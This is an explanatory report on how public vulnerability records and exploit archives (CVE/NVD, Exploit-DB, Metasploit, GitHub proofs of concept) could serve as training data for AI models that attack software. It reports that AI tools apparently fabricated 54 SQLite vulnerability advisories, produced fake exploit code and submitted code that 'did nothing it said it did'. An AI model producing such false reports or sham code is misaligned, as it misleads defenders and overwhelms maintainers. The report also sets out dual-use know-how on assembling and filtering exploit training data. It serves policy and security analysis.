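# Public exploit archives and disclosure norms as training data for offensive cyber AI

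## Vulnerabilities, exploits and how a model learns from them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break its security rules. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to do something the owner did not allow, such as reading private files or taking over a server. For about three decades, security researchers have published both in open databases, mailing lists and code repositories, partly so that owners know what to repair and partly because newcomers learn from worked examples. Attackers have always been able to use the same material.

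Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now learn from published exploits as well, and the strongest of them find vulnerabilities and write exploits with little human help. This has raised the question of whether a model needs scarce data to learn to attack. If it does, whoever holds that data can limit who builds such a model, but they cannot if ordinary public text and code are enough.

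### The life of one flaw

React is a popular library for building websites. Version 19.0 and three later releases contained a mistake in how a part of React that runs on servers decoded incoming data. The mistake let anyone on the internet run their own code on the server without an account.

Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, found the flaw and reported it on November 29, 2025 to Meta, the company that had long maintained React. According to React's (2025) timeline, Meta's staff confirmed it the next day, and there was a fix by December 1. The developers then tested the fix with hosting companies, which also put temporary protections in place. On December 3 the developers released the fix and announced the flaw, but they held back the technical details until more users had installed the fix. The announcement gave the flaw a severity score of 10 out of 10 and the identifier CVE-2025-55182,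 which leads to its record in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Davidson called the flaw React2Shell.

The days between the report and the announcement were an embargo, a period in which the people who know of a vulnerability keep it from the public. Within hours of its end, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, saw groups linked to China exploiting the flaw. Much of the attack code in circulation at that point was useless. Davidson (2025) warned in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that many supposed demonstrations worked only on sites whose developers had deliberately exposed dangerous functions, which was a different problem. Genuine code appeared in public about 30 hours after the announcement, and Davidson released his own a few hours later. Attackers tried the bad code anyway. In The Record's *Chinese hackers exploiting React2Shell bug impacting countless websites, Amazon researchers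 say*, Amazon's CJ Moses describes one who made 116 attempts in an hour, apparently debugging against a live target. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's national response team, JPCERT/CC, describes a case in which several attackers exploited the flaw within a short time and someone defaced the website.

The last stage, installing the fix, is the slowest. A fix protects only those who install it, and many owners take weeks or never do. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025 and found that they took a median of 43 days to fully patch a vulnerability, up from 32 the year before, CyberScoop reported. The organisations had fully fixed 26% of the critical flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as already under attack. CISA added React2Shell to that list on December 5.

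*Windows of Vulnerability*, a paper from 2000, describes this sequence as birth, discovery, disclosure, the release of a fix, publication and automation, though not always in that order. Its case studies suggest that automation was the main cause of break-ins and that disclosure by itself mattered less. Intrusions rose sharply once somebody had packaged the attack as a script that others could run.

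A vulnerability can go undiscovered for many years. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a flaw that a model from the AI company Anthropic found in FFmpeg, a program many video services depend on. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when the surrounding code was rewritten. Every human reviewer and automated test missed it for the next sixteen years. The model produced an input that could crash the program, but the researchers doubted that anyone could easily build a working exploit from the flaw.

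### Proofs of concept, exploits, zero-days and n-days

Security researchers call that crash a proof of concept (PoC), meaning code that shows someone can trigger a vulnerability, though often not reliably enough for an attack. People use the term loosely, and many files with "PoC" in the name are complete exploits or, as with React2Shell, demonstrate nothing. The distinction still matters. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a PoC establishes only that a bug is reachable or reproducible, not whether an attacker could do harm with it. They add that an attacker may get just one attempt at a real target, so an exploit that works only some of the time is much less useful than one that works every time.

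*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models could produce a proof of concept (PoC) and a working exploit. The researchers gave Anthropic's models 18 recent security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked first for a PoC, meaning input that crashed only the unrepaired version, and then for a working exploit. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, produced 14 PoCs and 8 exploits. Opus 4.8 produced nearly as many PoCs, 11, but only 2 exploits. The researchers tested the engine outside the full browser, so even a working exploit was only one component of an attack on a real user.

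A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix was available when someone found or used it. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* explains that the name refers to the number of days the vendor has known about the flaw. Definitions vary, so figures from different sources may not be comparable. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts a flaw only if attackers exploited it before a patch was public, which would exclude the FFmpeg flaw. Google's analysts tracked 90 zero-days in 2025 under this narrow definition.

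An n-day is a vulnerability that is publicly known, usually with a fix that some users have not installed. React2Shell changed from a zero-day to an n-day on December 3. An n-day can still be dangerous because anyone can compare the old code with the fixed code and see what the developers changed. Specialists used to take a long time to work back from that change to an exploit. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour.

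### Pretraining, post-training and lookup

Developers build a model in stages, of which pretraining is the first and by far the largest. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of text and code, much of it gathered from the web, and adjusts its internal connections until it has absorbed the patterns. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing. Security material can end up in the collection without anyone choosing it. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's simulated attacks on clients, observes that any public blog post, code repository or recorded talk about a technique can become training data. Outsiders usually cannot find out whether a particular one did, because developers publish little about what they train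 on.

Post-training follows, and here the developer does choose what the model learns from. It can train the model further on selected examples of good work. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), for instance, started from write-ups in which competitors explain how they solved hacking-contest puzzles, and converted them into trajectories, which are simulated step-by-step records of an agent (a model that issues commands and reacts to the results) working on the same puzzle. The developer can also put the model in a practice environment, a runnable copy of vulnerable software with an automatic check, and reward the attempts that succeed. This method suits security because an exploit either works or fails, which makes the check easy to write.

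Post-training can also work with very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. A small private collection could therefore be valuable, but a rival with access to a good enough model may be able to generate a replacement.

Lookup is the simplest way to give a model information about vulnerabilities, and it requires no training. A user can paste a CVE record into the conversation, connect the model to web search, or attach a database for it to consult. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers experimented with a coding-agent add-on containing a condensed library of more than 85,000 vulnerability cases, which the Chinese bug-reporting platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. Google's analysts say the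 add-on steers the model to examine code like an experienced reviewer, but they give no measurement of how much it helped.

Even if a developer removes every exploit from a training set, a model with an internet connection can still look exploits up when someone asks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes this one of its main objections to relying on control of training data.

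### Knowledge of flaws and transferable skill

A model might learn from one published exploit where a particular version of a particular program breaks. It might also learn more general methods, such as where to look for similar mistakes, what to try when the first attempt fails, and how to get from a crash to control of the machine. Knowledge of the specific flaw and knowledge of the methods stay useful for different lengths of time.

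Knowledge of a particular flaw loses value as owners install the fix, which happens faster for some products than others. Firefox updates itself in the background, while Xiao and colleagues note that industrial control systems and medical devices may wait for fixed maintenance windows or depend on a vendor that controls the firmware. An old exploit can therefore stay useful against neglected machines for years, but eventually no vulnerable machines remain.

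Transferable skill remains useful after a vulnerability is patched, and *CyberForge* (2026) offers fairly clean evidence that training can supply it separately from knowledge of particular targets. The researchers inserted 1,034 artificial flaws into 80 real C and C++ projects, ran each one to confirm that it was genuine, and trained models on records of agents working on them. These flaws exist nowhere outside the experiment, so knowing them is no help in attacking real software. The trained models still improved by 3.3 to 14.7 percentage points on SEC-bench, a security benchmark, in all six configurations. They also improved on PatchEval, a benchmark made up entirely of software in Go, JavaScript and Python. *CyberForge* presents this as a resource for defenders, and gains on such benchmarks are not direct proof of better attacks. But Carlini and colleagues report that the improvements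 that made Mythos Preview better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them.

A second experiment by Xiao and colleagues shows how a model combines its own skill with information it looks up. They used 21 flaws in the core of Windows that were newer than any tested model's training data, so no model could have memorised them. Each model received what an attacker would have on the day of the fix, including the program before and after the fix and Microsoft's short public notice. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws and turned 8 into complete exploits. Everything it knew about these particular flaws came from the files it was given, but it already had the skill to use that information.

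It is harder to say where that ability came from. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for it, and they attribute it to general progress in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Their account does not settle whether public exploits contributed. Training data drawn from a large share of the web presumably includes a good deal of security research, whether or not anyone intended it to.

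### What data would have to be like to be worth withholding

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) argues that models are held back by a lack of detailed security testing records. The records it describes include full sequences of requests and responses, attacks in several stages and, above all, failures, which hardly anyone writes up. The researchers work for a company that makes specialised security models, so the diagnosis suits their business. It is also in tension with their own method, because they trained those models on attack and defence records they had generated themselves. If a small company can generate a substitute, the holders of the real records have less power than the argument suggests.

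Zhuo and colleagues agree that records of complex real attacks are hard to obtain, partly because releasing them raises ethical problems. But they think the main danger is a model's general reasoning and programming ability, which would remain even if developers removed explicit exploit examples from the training data. This is a position paper, and its claim needs testing on models trained on filtered data. It is right, though, that scarcity alone is not enough, because data can be rare and still make no difference to who can build an attacking model. Four questions help to identify which data does make a difference.

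1. Is it unpublished? A developer can leave public data out of its own training set but cannot take it away from anybody else.
2. Is it in few hands? Withholding requires the holders to agree and to guard what they have. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 spying campaign whose targets included technology companies' intellectual property, potentially with source code, which could help the intruders find new zero-days.
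3. Does it teach skill that other data do not? If artificial flaws, contest write-ups or ordinary programming practice produce the same ability, keeping this collection back achieves little.
4. Does it stay secret long enough to matter? An embargo ends on a date, and before then there may be a leak or a rediscovery, in which someone else finds the same flaw independently.

The details of React2Shell did well on the first two criteria for four days, from November 29 to December 3, while they were unpublished and known only to Davidson, a collaborator, engineers at a few companies, and some hosting providers. Any large pretraining run takes longer than that. As one example among many thousands, the flaw would probably have taught a model little that it could not learn elsewhere, and by December 5 anyone could look up a working PoC. A security firm's private logs of its failed attempts are a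 more promising candidate, since nobody has set a date for publishing them.

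## What CVE and NVD records contain

React2Shell is one entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, which gained more than 17,000 records in November 2026. Anyone assembling security data for a model would probably start with this list, because its identifiers link much of what people publish about a flaw. The records explain very little about how to attack anything. This is partly by design, since the list began as an index.

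### Why MITRE started the list

MITRE, a non-profit that does technical work for the US government, proposed the CVE list in January 1999 because its security tools used different names for the same flaws. Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, gave the example of a 1991 weakness in NFS, a system for sharing files across a network. It was listed as "nfs-guess" in a commercial database and "NFS file handle guessing check" in a scanning tool, while the response centre CERT had covered it with other flaws in an advisory under a third title. It was also unclear how many NFS flaws existed. The scanner made 13 separate checks, all citing the same 6 CERT advisories, and searches of two databases returned 20 entries and 4 entries. Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) mentions another flaw that reportedly had 10 names.

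Reconciling N such databases pair by pair takes on the order of N² mappings, while mapping each one to a common list takes only N. Mann and Christey wanted the list to provide that link "and nothing more". They compared it with the plain list of 33 elements that French chemists drew up in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev's periodic table.

*The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) describes the first draft of the CVE list. Each entry consisted of a name and a short description, with just enough detail for an expert to tell one flaw from another. The description was "not intended to provide educational value" for readers such as system administrators, who would have to look in a fuller database. MITRE's team accepted that any public discussion of vulnerabilities might help an attacker, but judged the benefits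 greater. Some of the material was already circulating among attackers, since one source for the draft's 663 entries was an exploit database on a well-known hacker site.

### Who assigns the identifiers

MITRE still maintains the list, with CISA as its sponsor, but shares the work with CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign identifiers and publish records. They include software vendors, open-source projects, security researchers, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA whose scope best fits the flaw, often the vendor, the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, the programme has to decide whether the flaw is real and, if it is, find someone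 else to assign the identifier. MITRE is one of the CNAs of last resort.

Several of these rules affect what a data collector would find. A record cannot be the sole initial disclosure of a flaw, so it must link to a separate public web page about the flaw. Flaws planted for teaching or research cannot receive identifiers, which excludes those in *CyberForge*. CNAs should also leave out products that were never publicly available, such as a bank's in-house software. The list is therefore a sample of the flaws that people chose to report in publicly available software.

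### What a record holds

Every CVE record has to name at least one product that is or may be affected, describe the flaw in English and link to a public reference. It also has to state the type or cause of the flaw, although since August 2026 a CNA may leave this out until it knows.

The CVE Program suggests a template for the description that includes the type of problem, the affected product, version and component, the type of attacker, the effect of the attack, and how the attacker achieves it. For React2Shell, the description might read "unsafe decoding of incoming data in the server part of React 19.0 and three later releases allows anyone on the internet to run code without an account". A reader can learn from that sentence what went wrong and how bad it is, but not how to reproduce the attack.

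A CNA can use optional fields to give the source files and functions that contain the flaw, the configuration an attack requires, workarounds, a timeline, credits and text about exploits. CNAs are not required to include exploit code, and records seldom contain any. When such code is public, the record usually links to it in an archive such as Exploit-DB or on GitHub.

### What the NVD adds

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which began in 1999 under another name. The NVD usually copies a new CVE record within about an hour. Analysts then use the record's references and other public information to add labels, a process NIST calls enrichment.

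One label is a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on judgements such as how complex the attack is and what privileges the attacker needs beforehand. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and anything above that is critical. Another label classifies the flaw by type using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). NIST's *Understanding Vulnerability Detail Pages* explains that NVD analysts use a shortened version of this catalogue, chosen for labelling published vulnerabilities. Analysts also list the affected products in a standard machine-readable form, so that a company's software can check them against what it has installed. They tag the record's links too, marking them as patches or vendor advisories, for example.

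| Part of the record | Who supplies it | What a learner could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | CNA | The kind of mistake, where it is and what an attacker gains |
| Products and versions | CNA, standardised by the NVD | Which releases to compare |
| Files and functions (optional) | CNA | Where in the code to look |
| Weakness class (CWE) | CNA, CISA or NVD | Which flaws in unrelated products are alike |
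| Severity score (CVSS) | CNA, CISA or NVD | Someone's estimate of how easy and how damaging an attack would be |
| Links and their tags | CNA, with additions by CISA and the NVD | The way to the fix, the advisory and sometimes an exploit |

The tag that marks a link as the fix may be the most useful of these for training. A collector can use it to gather code from before and after thousands of repairs, each with a description and a weakness class. A model could learn from these pairs what a particular kind of mistake looks like. The record doesn't explain how to turn the mistake into an attack, but a capable model may be able to work that out from the fix.

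Severity scores are weaker training data because people disagree about them. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) describes a test in which three of the office's specialists scored a random sample of vulnerabilities, with two of them independently scoring each one. The two agreed on every judgement for only 8 of the 69 vulnerabilities they completed, or 12%. An AI model was about as inconsistent. This is a strict measure, since two people can differ on one judgement and still reach similar scores. NIST objected that its own analysts train for months and double-check their work. Even so, a model trained to predict these scores partly learns the habits of whoever assigned them.

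### From 4,417 records a month to 17,223

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, processes every record on the CVE list. The monthly counts in its *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to about 28,000 records in 2023, 40,000 in 2024 and 47,800 in 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,417 in February 2026 to 17,223 in November. By December 5, the total for 2026 had passed 109,000, more than twice the 2025 total.

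Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites two forecasts of the year's CVE total. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, predicted 50,000, and Jerry Gamblin at Cisco predicted 70,135. By Epoch's counts, the list passed the higher figure in September.

Part of the longer rise comes from changes in who reports what. The Linux project became a CNA in February 2024 and began assigning identifiers to thousands of bug fixes that its developers had carried over to older versions. This raised the totals for 2024 and 2025, but it does not necessarily mean that Linux became less secure. Epoch AI warns that reporting practices vary widely between organisations, and that it counts records by the date they appeared, which can be long after someone found the flaw.

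The steep rise in 2026 probably has more to do with AI. Epoch notes that a large jump in reports coincided with Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. Anthropic had given the model to selected partners to look for flaws in their own software, and said by May 22 that it had identified more than ten thousand serious bugs, not all of them public yet. However, April had slightly fewer records than March, and the monthly count did not approach 10,000 until July. The delay makes sense if vendors were fixing flaws before publishing them. Harold Booth, who works on the NVD at NIST, also told a conference in April that his team was having to add more product names, largely because of discovery tools built on language models. This evidence does not show how many of the 109,000 flaws were found by a model, since Epoch's counts do not separate them.

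Judging by their severity scores, the additional records are not mainly trivial. The share of new records with a high or critical score was 43% in February, 58% in August and 46% in November.

### NIST stops trying to label everything

NIST had fallen behind well before this surge. Its contract for analysts lapsed in February 2024, enrichment almost stopped, and the replacement team was not fully trained until that November. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. CISA had started a labelling programme that overlapped heavily with NIST's, but it stopped writing product lists in December 2024, partly because they took so long. That left NIST as the only government source for them.

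On April 15, 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to enrich every record. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up. NIST now gives priority to flaws that are on CISA's list of those already under attack, in software the federal government uses, or in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. Other records, including the backlog from before March 2026, still appear in the NVD but have no date for enrichment. Users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA had already provided one.

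Given the numbers since then, NIST probably could not have continued as before. The inspector general's evaluation found that analysts had never processed more than 5,000 records in a month, less than a third of the number that arrived in November.

NIST's longer-term answer is automation. On August 12 it asked for public comment on rebuilding the NVD for a field shaped by AI and "machine-consumable security data", as Poireault (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*. The request had 30 questions and a deadline of October 13. Its topics included whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for use with AI, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). NIST is also building an enrichment tool, V-etalon, which its *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes as using AI to help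 label records. If tools like this take over, models trained on NVD labels will increasingly learn from another model's output. Those labels may be no worse than the ones overworked analysts produce, but the inspector general's test gives little reason to expect agreement on severity.

### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

In late July 2026, a newly created GitHub repository published 55 advisories, many of them about SQLite, a small database engine embedded in other programs. Some soon had published CVE records. Researchers at the security company JFrog checked the advisories and concluded that 54 were completely fabricated, probably by a language model (Berger, 2026, *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*). The other described a real bug, but its details were unverified.

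The JFrog team tested six of the SQLite entries by building the versions of SQLite named in the advisories and running each supposed proof of concept with a tool that detects memory errors. Nothing crashed. One advisory attributed the bug to a function that did not exist in the version it named, and another cited line 3,555 of a file that had 2,706 lines. Berger gives less detail about the other 49, and one of the signs he mentions, the output of an AI-text detector, is weak evidence by itself. But a post on the SQLite User Forum (2026) reports that a random sample also found no valid entries.

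These six records had plenty of labels, including critical scores for three and, for some, a standard product entry for a specific SQLite version. Red Hat, which distributes Linux, scored one of the imaginary flaws 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6. Berger blames the decline since 2024 of NVD analysis, which he says used to act as a safety net. He may be giving the old system too much credit. NVD analysts worked from public documents, and Berger points out that no step in the current process requires anyone to reproduce a bug.

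Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, offers a simpler explanation. MITRE and most other CNAs that assign identifiers for software they do not make rely on the honesty of the person reporting, because they often lack both the money and the access to check. MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch quickly, on July 31, but SQLite is well known and has attentive developers and a public list of its real vulnerabilities. A made-up flaw in an obscure program might stay on the CVE list for years.

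### A larger list with fewer independent checks

Anyone can download the whole CVE list, so there is no practical way to keep this material from AI developers. In the 30 days before April 7, 2026, the NVD had about 300,000 users, who together downloaded an average of 22 terabytes a day.

The share of new CVE records with a severity score has risen. In January 2022, 47% lacked a score in any of the formats Epoch counts. In November 2026 only 9% did, because the organisations that write the records now usually provide one. But second opinions from people with no stake in the product have become scarcer, as have the standard product lists that only NIST's analysts were still writing for the government.

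Incomplete records hurt defenders more than people collecting training data. A hospital that relies on automatic matching between the NVD and its own equipment may not hear about a flaw whose record has no standard product entry. A developer training a model can do without that entry, follow the links to the fix, and have another model assign the weakness class. The number of records published each year has more than doubled, which mostly helps such a developer, provided the flaws are real.

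Invented records are fairly easy to spot when the software is open source. JFrog's advice includes looking for a link to an actual code change and confirming that the function in question exists, and a collector could automate both checks. A stricter collector could build the old version of the software and keep only the flaws that a test can trigger. Closed-source products are harder to check because outsiders cannot read the code and may have only the vendor's short notice to compare with the record.

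## Exploit-DB, Metasploit and proof-of-concept code on GitHub

Some CVE records link to exploit code published elsewhere. Cyentia, a research company that sells data on published exploits, names three main sources of such code. Exploit-DB is an archive of scripts. Metasploit is a toolkit that security testers use to break into a client's network with permission. GitHub is a general code-hosting site where anyone can post an exploit without approval or testing. The same exploit often ends up in all three, though someone has to test it before it enters Metasploit.

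### Exploit-DB

A hacker called str0ke started the archive in early 2004, after FrSIRT, an existing source of exploits, became private and began charging. It took the name of milw0rm, a hacking group he had helped lead. According to the Exploit Database's own history, people came to trust milw0rm because someone verified every exploit before it went up, and this work grew with the site's popularity. In July 2009 str0ke announced that he was closing the site, but the next day he agreed to keep it going until he found a successor. OffSec, a company that trains penetration testers and sells their services, took over that November. *Offensive Security Exploit Archive Online* (2009) announced that OffSec had recreated the milw0rm database and was accepting new exploits.

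OffSec runs the Exploit Database as a free public service. Its staff gather exploits from mailing lists and other public sources, and outsiders submit more by email. The guidelines ask for one original exploit per email, with a standard header that includes the author, the date, the affected version and the system the author tested it on. OffSec rejects exploits for particular live websites and for several kinds of minor flaw, including those that require administrator access. When possible, staff test the exploit in a lab and store a copy of the vulnerable program.

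Anyone can download the whole collection. OffSec used to reserve some of the labels for partners, but its *Exploit Database 2022 Update* (2022) announced that everyone would get them. These labels include the CVE identifier, a link to the stored copy of the program, and a field that shows whether OffSec's team confirmed that the exploit works. Someone assembling training data can use that last field to keep only the confirmed exploits.

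Vulners, a vulnerability search engine, listed 47,884 Exploit-DB entries in June 2026, but the archive takes up little space. Its old GitHub copy is 228 megabytes, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Ecosyste.ms also lists the licence as version 2 of the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone copy and change the files, and redistribute them under the same terms.

Exploit-DB adds new entries irregularly. VulnCheck (2023), another company that sells exploit data, found that the site published very little in early 2023 until dozens of exploits appeared at the end of March. Exploits can still wait weeks to be published. One that its author dated March 25, 2026 went up on May 7.

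### Metasploit

The security researcher H. D. Moore created Metasploit in 2003, and the security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009. It consists of modules that each do one job. An exploit module takes advantage of a particular flaw. The code that runs on the machine afterwards is a separate payload, which the user picks from a shared set. Auxiliary modules do other work, such as checking whether a server has a flaw, and post modules operate on a machine the tester already controls.

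Because of this division, exploit authors have relatively little to write. Under Metasploit's *Acceptance Guidelines*, authors should use the framework's shared code for tasks such as network connections, and list only the target systems on which they have tested the exploit. As a result, exploits for unrelated programs have the same layout and kinds of options.

Authors submit Metasploit modules as public pull requests on GitHub. The contribution rules require them to explain how to set up the vulnerable software, document the module and show the output of a successful run against a lab machine. Reviewers then carry out the test steps themselves. The maintainers close submissions without evidence. They accept code written with AI if the author has tested it, but they mention several AI submissions with neat-looking code that "did nothing it said it did". The rules also suggest that beginners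 start by converting an Exploit-DB entry, since the vulnerable program is usually available there for testing.

Every Metasploit exploit module has a reliability rank. An "excellent" exploit never crashes the target, and an "average" one succeeds at least half the time on common systems. A "manual" exploit, the lowest rank, succeeds 15% of the time or less, or needs special configuration to be useful. New modules must use a BSD or MIT licence, which lets people reuse the code for almost any purpose.

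Metasploit is small because all this checking takes time. Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 6.5 Released* (2026) reports a total of about 4,500 exploit, auxiliary and post modules, 422 of them added in the previous two years. Growth has also slowed. Rapid7's *Metasploit End of Year Wrapup* (2015) reports 136 new exploits, 98 auxiliary modules and 34 post modules in one year, while Rapid7's *Metasploit 2025 Annual Wrap-Up* (2026) reports 139 new modules in total.

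Version 6.5 also added a server that lets AI applications search the modules. The server's functions for acting on other machines are off unless the operator enables them.

### GitHub

Most new exploit code goes to GitHub. Cyentia's *Revisiting GitHub as a Source for Exploits* (2021) estimated that about 38 exploits for CVEs appeared there each week, compared with 8 on Exploit-DB and almost 3 in Metasploit. Nobody reviews exploits before they are posted to GitHub, and there is no required format, so a repository might hold a careful script with instructions or nothing but a title. Authors choose their own licence. Those who choose none keep ordinary copyright, but GitHub's terms still allow other users to view a public repository and fork it, which means copying it to their own account.

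Forks make the collection of proof-of-concept code on GitHub look much bigger than it is. For a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Exploring the landscape of CVE-related Proof-of-Concepts published on GitHub*, Robin The (2026) downloaded every public repository found by searching for CVE identifiers from 2016 to 2024. Of the 87,832 repositories, 74,688 (85%) were forks. Robin The then computed a fingerprint of each repository's latest contents to count identical copies only once, which left 19,988 repositories covering 6,531 CVEs. Some of the repositories contained no exploit, because the search required only a mention of a CVE.

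VulnCheck's staff review new exploit code from GitHub and elsewhere and decide what to include in the company's database. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that they reviewed about 20,000 exploits in 2025 and more than 17,800 between January and mid-August 2026. GitHub supplies 14% to 20% of the exploit code they track each year. They had accepted about 51% of what they found there for the past couple of years, but this fell to about 45% in 2026.

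The most common reason for rejection is that there is no exploit. Many repositories are empty placeholders, summaries of the flaw, or scripts that only check whether a system is vulnerable. Fakes are the next most common reason, and in 2026 they were increasingly AI-generated. Peterson describes one for a flaw in libssh2, a component for encrypted connections. Its description was a longer restatement of the CVE record, and its code left out a step needed to reach the flaw. The team also rejects forks, deliberately unreadable code, links to sites that demand payment, and malware aimed at whoever runs it. In one case, someone reposted VulnCheck's own scanner for a flaw with a few added lines that downloaded malware.

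VulnCheck sells the filtered version of this data, so it has a reason to emphasise how bad the unfiltered version is. But its figures are not evidence that real exploits are becoming scarcer. At the pace of the first seven and a half months of 2026, the team would review about 28,000 exploits that year, about 40% more than in 2025. If GitHub's share of the total held steady, the number of accepted GitHub exploits would rise by about a quarter, even at the lower acceptance rate.

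### Small and clean, or large and noisy

| | Exploit-DB | Metasploit | PoCs on GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| How code gets in | By email, or OffSec's staff collect it | Proposed change, after review | Anyone posts it |
| Checking | Lab test when possible | Author and reviewer both test | None |
| Format | Any language, standard header | One language and layout | Anything |
| Licence | GNU General Public License | BSD or MIT for new modules | Author's choice, or none |
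| Size | 47,884 entries (June 2026) | About 4,500 modules (July 2026) | 19,988 distinct repositories (2024) |

Per item, Metasploit is the best training material of the three. Its modules share the same layout, so the differences between them mostly reflect the specifics of each flaw. The rank, list of tested targets and documentation serve as ready-made labels. Its 4,500 modules are a tiny amount of data for pretraining, but several times the 1,000 examples that have been enough for some fine-tuning.

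Metasploit's uniform modules leave much of their work to shared code, so a model trained only on them might learn to write for Metasploit without learning what that code does. The selection is also narrow, because the guidelines favour attacks that end in control of a machine. They describe most attacks on web applications as "generally uninteresting" unless they reliably achieve that or leak something useful.

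The public review of each module may be as instructive as the finished code. It can include setup instructions, test output, a reviewer's objections and the author's corrections, which together show much more of the working process than a polished script does. Reviews don't include everything the author tried before submitting, but they make public data on how people get exploits to work less scarce than it might seem from the archives alone.

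Exploit-DB is broader and less consistent. Many of its entries attack forum software and small web servers that hardly anyone has run for years, so they are of little use as attacks, but the mistakes they exploit may well recur in newer programs. Researchers have already fine-tuned models on it. Exploit-DB also stores copies of vulnerable programs, so a collector can test an exploit against the right version.

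Anyone collecting exploits from GitHub has to clean the data themselves. Removing duplicates is easy, as Robin The's fingerprints show, and it eliminates more than three quarters of the repositories. Finding out which of the rest work takes much more work, because someone has to obtain and run the vulnerable software. Peterson notes that many commercial security products skip this step and take in GitHub PoCs indiscriminately. A model trained that way would see a lot of code that looks like a working exploit but does nothing. One shortcut is to use VulnCheck's exploit database, which lists repositories that have passed VulnCheck's checks. The additions on September 18, 2026 included code for a Windows flaw from 2009, so people are still publishing exploits for very old vulnerabilities.

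### Log4Shell in the archives

Log4j is a free logging component used by a huge number of Java programs. Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), a flaw in Log4j that let attackers run their own code on vulnerable servers, became public in December 2021. Exploit code then appeared on Exploit-DB, in Metasploit and on GitHub.

| Date | Where | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| December 9, 2021 | GitHub | Proof-of-concept code, soon followed by copies, variants and scanners |
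| December 10 | CVE list and NVD | The record, with a description and references; CISA listed the flaw as under attack the same day |
| December 14 | Exploit-DB | One script for running code on a server and another for extracting information |
| Later in December | Metasploit | A module that checks whether a server is vulnerable |
| January 2022 | Metasploit | A module that exploits the flaw |

Exploit code came first from the least reliable source and last from the most reliable. A few days made an enormous difference to companies trying to protect their servers that December, but they make almost no difference for training. A developer that collected its data any time after January 2022 could have had every version, from the first rough scripts to the tested module, along with a CVE record connecting them.

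The early code on GitHub also appeared a day before the CVE record, which is not unusual. Robin The found that people create these repositories mostly around the date of disclosure, and sometimes before the record is published. Someone who waits for the CVE list and then follows its links will therefore miss the earliest code, though not much of the code overall.

### How many vulnerabilities have a public exploit

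Log4Shell has an unusual amount of code written about it. Most CVEs have none in these archives. In April 2026, Exploit Intelligence Platform's *Latest Vulnerabilities with Public Exploits*, a page that combines Exploit-DB, Metasploit, GitHub and a set of scanner templates, listed 53,712 entries with exploits against a total of 346,880 CVEs, or about 15%.

That fraction is probably too high. The entries include many old flaws that the site marks as "PRE-CVE". These have no CVE number, so they should not count in the numerator or the denominator. The GitHub portion presumably also contains some of the fakes and placeholders that VulnCheck rejects, and the CVE list has grown by tens of thousands of records since April. On the other hand, the page would not include exploits published only in a blog post or conference talk.

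Exploit Intelligence Platform's *Exploit Database* also listed a larger total, 151,961 exploits in August 2026. That figure can mislead because it includes written accounts as well as code, and a famous flaw can have hundreds of items.

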